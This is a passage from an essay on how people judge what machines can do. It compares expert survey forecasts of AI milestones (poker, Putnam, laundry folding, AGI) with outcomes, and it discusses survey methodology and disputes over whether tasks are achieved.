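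Perception shows the problem best. In 1951 it meant recognising the same thing under changed conditions. In 2016, a year after the vote appeared, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about a similar ability for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The researchers estimated when a machine would be able to see one labelled picture of a new object and then recognise the object in real scenes as well as a typical person. Their combined answer was about nine years. Either the people who voted in 2015 overrated machines or they were thinking of an easier task, such as reading a barcode.

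A vote is still useful to a designer who wants to know how far operators will trust a machine. People who overrate the machine are likely to check it less.

### What designers use

The evidence on which function allocation techniques practitioners use is old. The review by Older and colleagues that found Fitts-type lists were still the most widely used dates from 1997. The lists may be popular more because they are convenient than because they give good results. Stanton and Young, in *Is utility in the mind of the beholder*, describe a 1995 survey of six organisations in which the use of a product evaluation method depended heavily on how easy it was. That survey did not cover function allocation, but a half-page list is easier to use than most methods.

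More recent evidence suggests that many people who build machines pay little attention to human-factors research. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, looked at the 134 papers from a leading robotics conference in 2024. About 9 per cent had "human" in their titles, but the papers cited human-factors research very sparingly. This does not show that engineers have stopped comparing people with machines, since they may use an idea without citing it.

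De Winter and Eisma also tried replacing human participants with a language model. They showed one of Google's models pictures of nine instrument dials that Walter Grether, later one of Fitts's co-authors, had tested in 1949. The model's ratings of the dials correlated strongly with how often Grether's 176 participants had misread them and how long they had taken. If this worked generally, researchers could estimate the human side of a human-machine comparison before recruiting anyone. But because Grether's study is well known, the model may have learned its results during training. A better test would use unpublished dials.

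### Dated lists from AI researchers

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers was the first of a series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, with later rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that nearly all the questions in that year's round repeated those of 2016 and 2022. Each round asks when machines will be able to do certain tasks, so the results are in effect a list of what the respondents thought machines could not yet do, with a predicted date for each task.

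Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how the 2023 round produced its dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a task. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Suppose three people put the chance of success by 2030 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent. The average is 50, so the group's date is 2030, although only one of them put the chance by that year at 50 per cent.

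The table compares four of the 32 forecasts made in 2016 with what happened. Between 30 and 45 researchers answered each question.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | In July 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism checks | 2026 | In March 2023 GPT-4 earned the top grade on an American history exam for advanced school students that includes essays |
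| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | In October 2022 a record-setting robot took about two minutes per garment |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | In November 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90 |

DeepSeek reported its own score, and the problems had been public for almost a year. The evidence became stronger in December 2025, when the start-up Axiom published Lean-checked proofs for all twelve problems in that month's contest, although some took longer than the six hours students get.

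The 2016 forecast for poker was nearly right, the one for the Putnam mathematics competition was 25 years too late, and the one for folding laundry was too early. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents still expected a laundry-folding machine to be years away, though fewer than ten. The errors on laundry and the Putnam were in the direction Moravec's paradox would suggest.

These four tasks cannot show how accurate the whole survey was, because they are only an eighth of the list and were chosen because their outcomes are fairly clear. Even a perfect forecaster's 50 per cent dates would be too late for about half the tasks and too early for the rest. The definition of success also makes it hard to show that a task was not yet feasible. In the 2023 version, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, build a system for it within a year. A demonstration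 proves that a task is feasible, but the slow robot of 2022 does not prove that nobody could have built a faster one.

### Why the dates move

The surveys also ask some respondents when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and ask others the same question about every occupation.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
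| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is made of tasks, so the two columns should be close, but they are at least 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Forecasts also depend on the question's format. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities, and within 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked for years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to the answers and combining them also takes several judgement calls.

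The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier by the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey reached researchers from more conferences, but respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers, so the wider sample probably did not cause the jump. More likely, researchers changed their minds after seeing the new systems. Surveys of this kind therefore lag behind progress and give little warning of it.

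*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, while their forecasts for several nearer milestones became earlier. So few people answered both surveys that the shift to 2076 could be due to chance.

Respondents to the 2024 round answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. They answered before the release of GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra or any of the Claude models in the verdicts on the 1951 statements. Only 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied. The survey finds its respondents at conferences where the leading AI companies now publish less, so the sample probably has too few people from those companies,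 who are the most likely to have seen the newest systems.

### Forecasting panels

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of good political and economic forecasts, how likely a machine was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal result. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the experts scored about 0.84 on this question and the superforecasters about 0.95. The superforecasters' record did not make up for knowing less about the field here, though one question is weak evidence of anyone's general accuracy.

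In 2026 the institute's expert panel still expected general AI to be far off. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the institute's April and May survey, gives an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median forecast year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition is demanding, because the system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute also wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

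That 80 per cent is a forecast of what the panellists will say. The Forecasting Research Institute uses such questions when no measurement could settle the answer. It had reported a 23 per cent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, but corrected this after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most closely matched that scenario. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 panellists in 100 would choose it, the expected share would be 23 per cent, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

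### Who has been too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had predicted rapid progress in 2025. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated its speed, and most of what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

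The record looks different on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades the "loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had settled five. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four, including Hinton's about radiologists and one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, had failed because their dates were too early. The two records are compatible, because a site that collects loud predictions will include many that are too bold. Neither is a random sample of forecasts.

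Forecasters' accuracy over one year does not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as accurately as people who expected it later.

The errors in experts' predicted dates vary by task, so a list-maker cannot fix them with a single correction, such as subtracting five years. The wording of the tasks is more useful than the dates. In the laundry question, the machine must match the quality and speed of a specified worker, so a tester can apply the question to any new robot regardless of what anyone predicted in 2016. A Fitts list entry that only says people are better at "fine manipulation" gives a tester no such standard.

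### When people disagree that a task is done

Even a carefully worded task can leave room for argument. The 2016 survey asked when machines would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, including choosing which theorems to prove. Respondents expected this around 2059, and respondents to the 2023 survey expected it around 2045. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the collection in discussing how far AI can speed up research.

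A count of manuscripts is not enough to establish whether the release meets the 2016 description. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that a leading journal would want the theorem, and referees need months to decide. Somebody also has to establish whether the model or a mathematician chose the questions. Similar objections apply to the entries in the table of forecasts. For example, Pluribus beat professionals in an experiment but did not win the World Series of Poker, a tournament with thousands of entrants.

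Broad milestones are even harder to settle. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22 per cent of the researchers said that it already existed, while 52 per cent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The margin of error on the 22 per cent is about eight points, but the disagreement is too large to be explained by sampling error, and all of these researchers could have tried the same public systems.

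A designer can act before people agree on what a machine can do. If a failure would be dangerous, it is safer to assume the machine lacks a disputed ability until a test on the actual job shows otherwise. A teacher planning next year's homework should assume the machine has the ability, because students will use whatever works. A teacher who had relied on the 2016 forecast would have expected machine-written history essays about three years after GPT-4 could produce them.
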